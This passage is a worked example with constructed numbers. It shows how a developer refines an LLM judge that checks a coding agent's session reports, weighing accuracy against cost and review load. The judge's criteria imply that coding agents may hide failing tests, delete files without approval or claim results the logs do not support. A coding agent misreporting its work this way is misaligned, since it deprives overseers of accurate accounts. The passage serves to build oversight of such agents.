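The numbers in this example are made up. The developer labels 120 of the coding agent's sessions: 50 as "pass", 50 as "fail", and 20 as "undecided" because their logs are truncated. The developer sets aside another 100 sessions, half good and half bad, until the end.

The first judge makes one call per session and returns one verdict in free text. Six replies are unreadable, and 18 bad reports pass. When the developer asks about one criterion at a time, about half of these false passes become fails, which suggests that the judge missed conditions. Several others still pass after the developer removes the test run from the log, so those passes are unsupported. Rerunning the judge changes 3% of verdicts, and reformatting a report changes no more than that.

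The developer therefore adds five fixes:

1. A schema with retries.
2. The six-criterion rubric. Code runs the rounding function on the amounts in the bug report and checks that every changed file is in the billing directory. The judge handles the other four criteria in one call.
3. Separate calls for the test run, the disclosure of failures and the approval of deletions. Naming the failing tests shares a call with disclosure.
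4. An undecided verdict.
5. A checked quotation from the log for every pass on the test run, with one retry.

*Illustration with constructed numbers:*

| Version | Calls | Unreadable | Bad reports passed (of 50) | Good reports failed (of 50) | Good reports undecided (of 50) | Truncated logs given a pass or fail (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 120 | 6 | 18 | 3 | – | 19 |
| + schema | 120 | 0 | 20 | 3 | – | 20 |
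| + rubric and code | 120 | 0 | 17 | 4 | – | 20 |
| + separate calls | 276 | 0 | 8 | 6 | – | 20 |
| + undecided | 276 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 14 |
| + quotation | 300 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The judge looks worse with the schema only because two false passes had been hidden among the unreadable replies. Separate calls correct ten bad reports and break one (*p* = 0.012). The quotation rule corrects five and breaks none, which is not quite significant (*p* = 0.06). It is worth including for the truncated logs, where it corrects 11 verdicts and breaks none (*p* = 0.001).

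The developer leaves out order reversal because the judge never compares two reports, and style controls because the probe found no style bias. Voting helped on coding transcripts in tests by Peng and colleagues, but it would probably help little here because this judge rarely changes its verdict between runs, and its remaining errors recur on every run.

The final version averages 2.5 calls per session. Every session gets one call on the test run and one on disclosure, the 30% of sessions with deletions get a third, and there were 24 retries in total. With a transcript of 49,400 tokens, 500 output tokens per call and output at six times the input price, a session costs 2.5 times as much as with the first judge. If later calls read the transcript from a cache at a tenth of the price, it costs 1.2 times as much. Labeling is the larger expense, since about 500 labels for the three essential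 criteria take 100 hours at the 12 minutes per criterion that Peng and colleagues needed.

On the 100 unused sessions, the final judge passes 5 of 50 bad reports, fails 6 good ones and leaves 5 good ones undecided. The first judge with a schema passes 19 bad reports and fails 3 good ones. Suppose that in daily use 900 of every 1,000 reports are good, and a person reads every report that doesn't pass:

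| Per 1,000 reports | First judge with schema | Final judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bad reports that pass | 38 | 10 |
| Bad reports sent to a person | 62 | 90 |
| Good reports sent to a person | 54 | 198 |
| Share of reviewed reports that are bad | 53% | 31% |

The final judge catches 28 more bad reports but requires 172 more reviews, about six for each additional bad report caught. MagicSchool moved in the opposite direction because its analysts' time was scarce and its evaluators did not block anything. If a hidden test failure in a billing program is worse than six extra reviews, the developer should keep the stricter judge.
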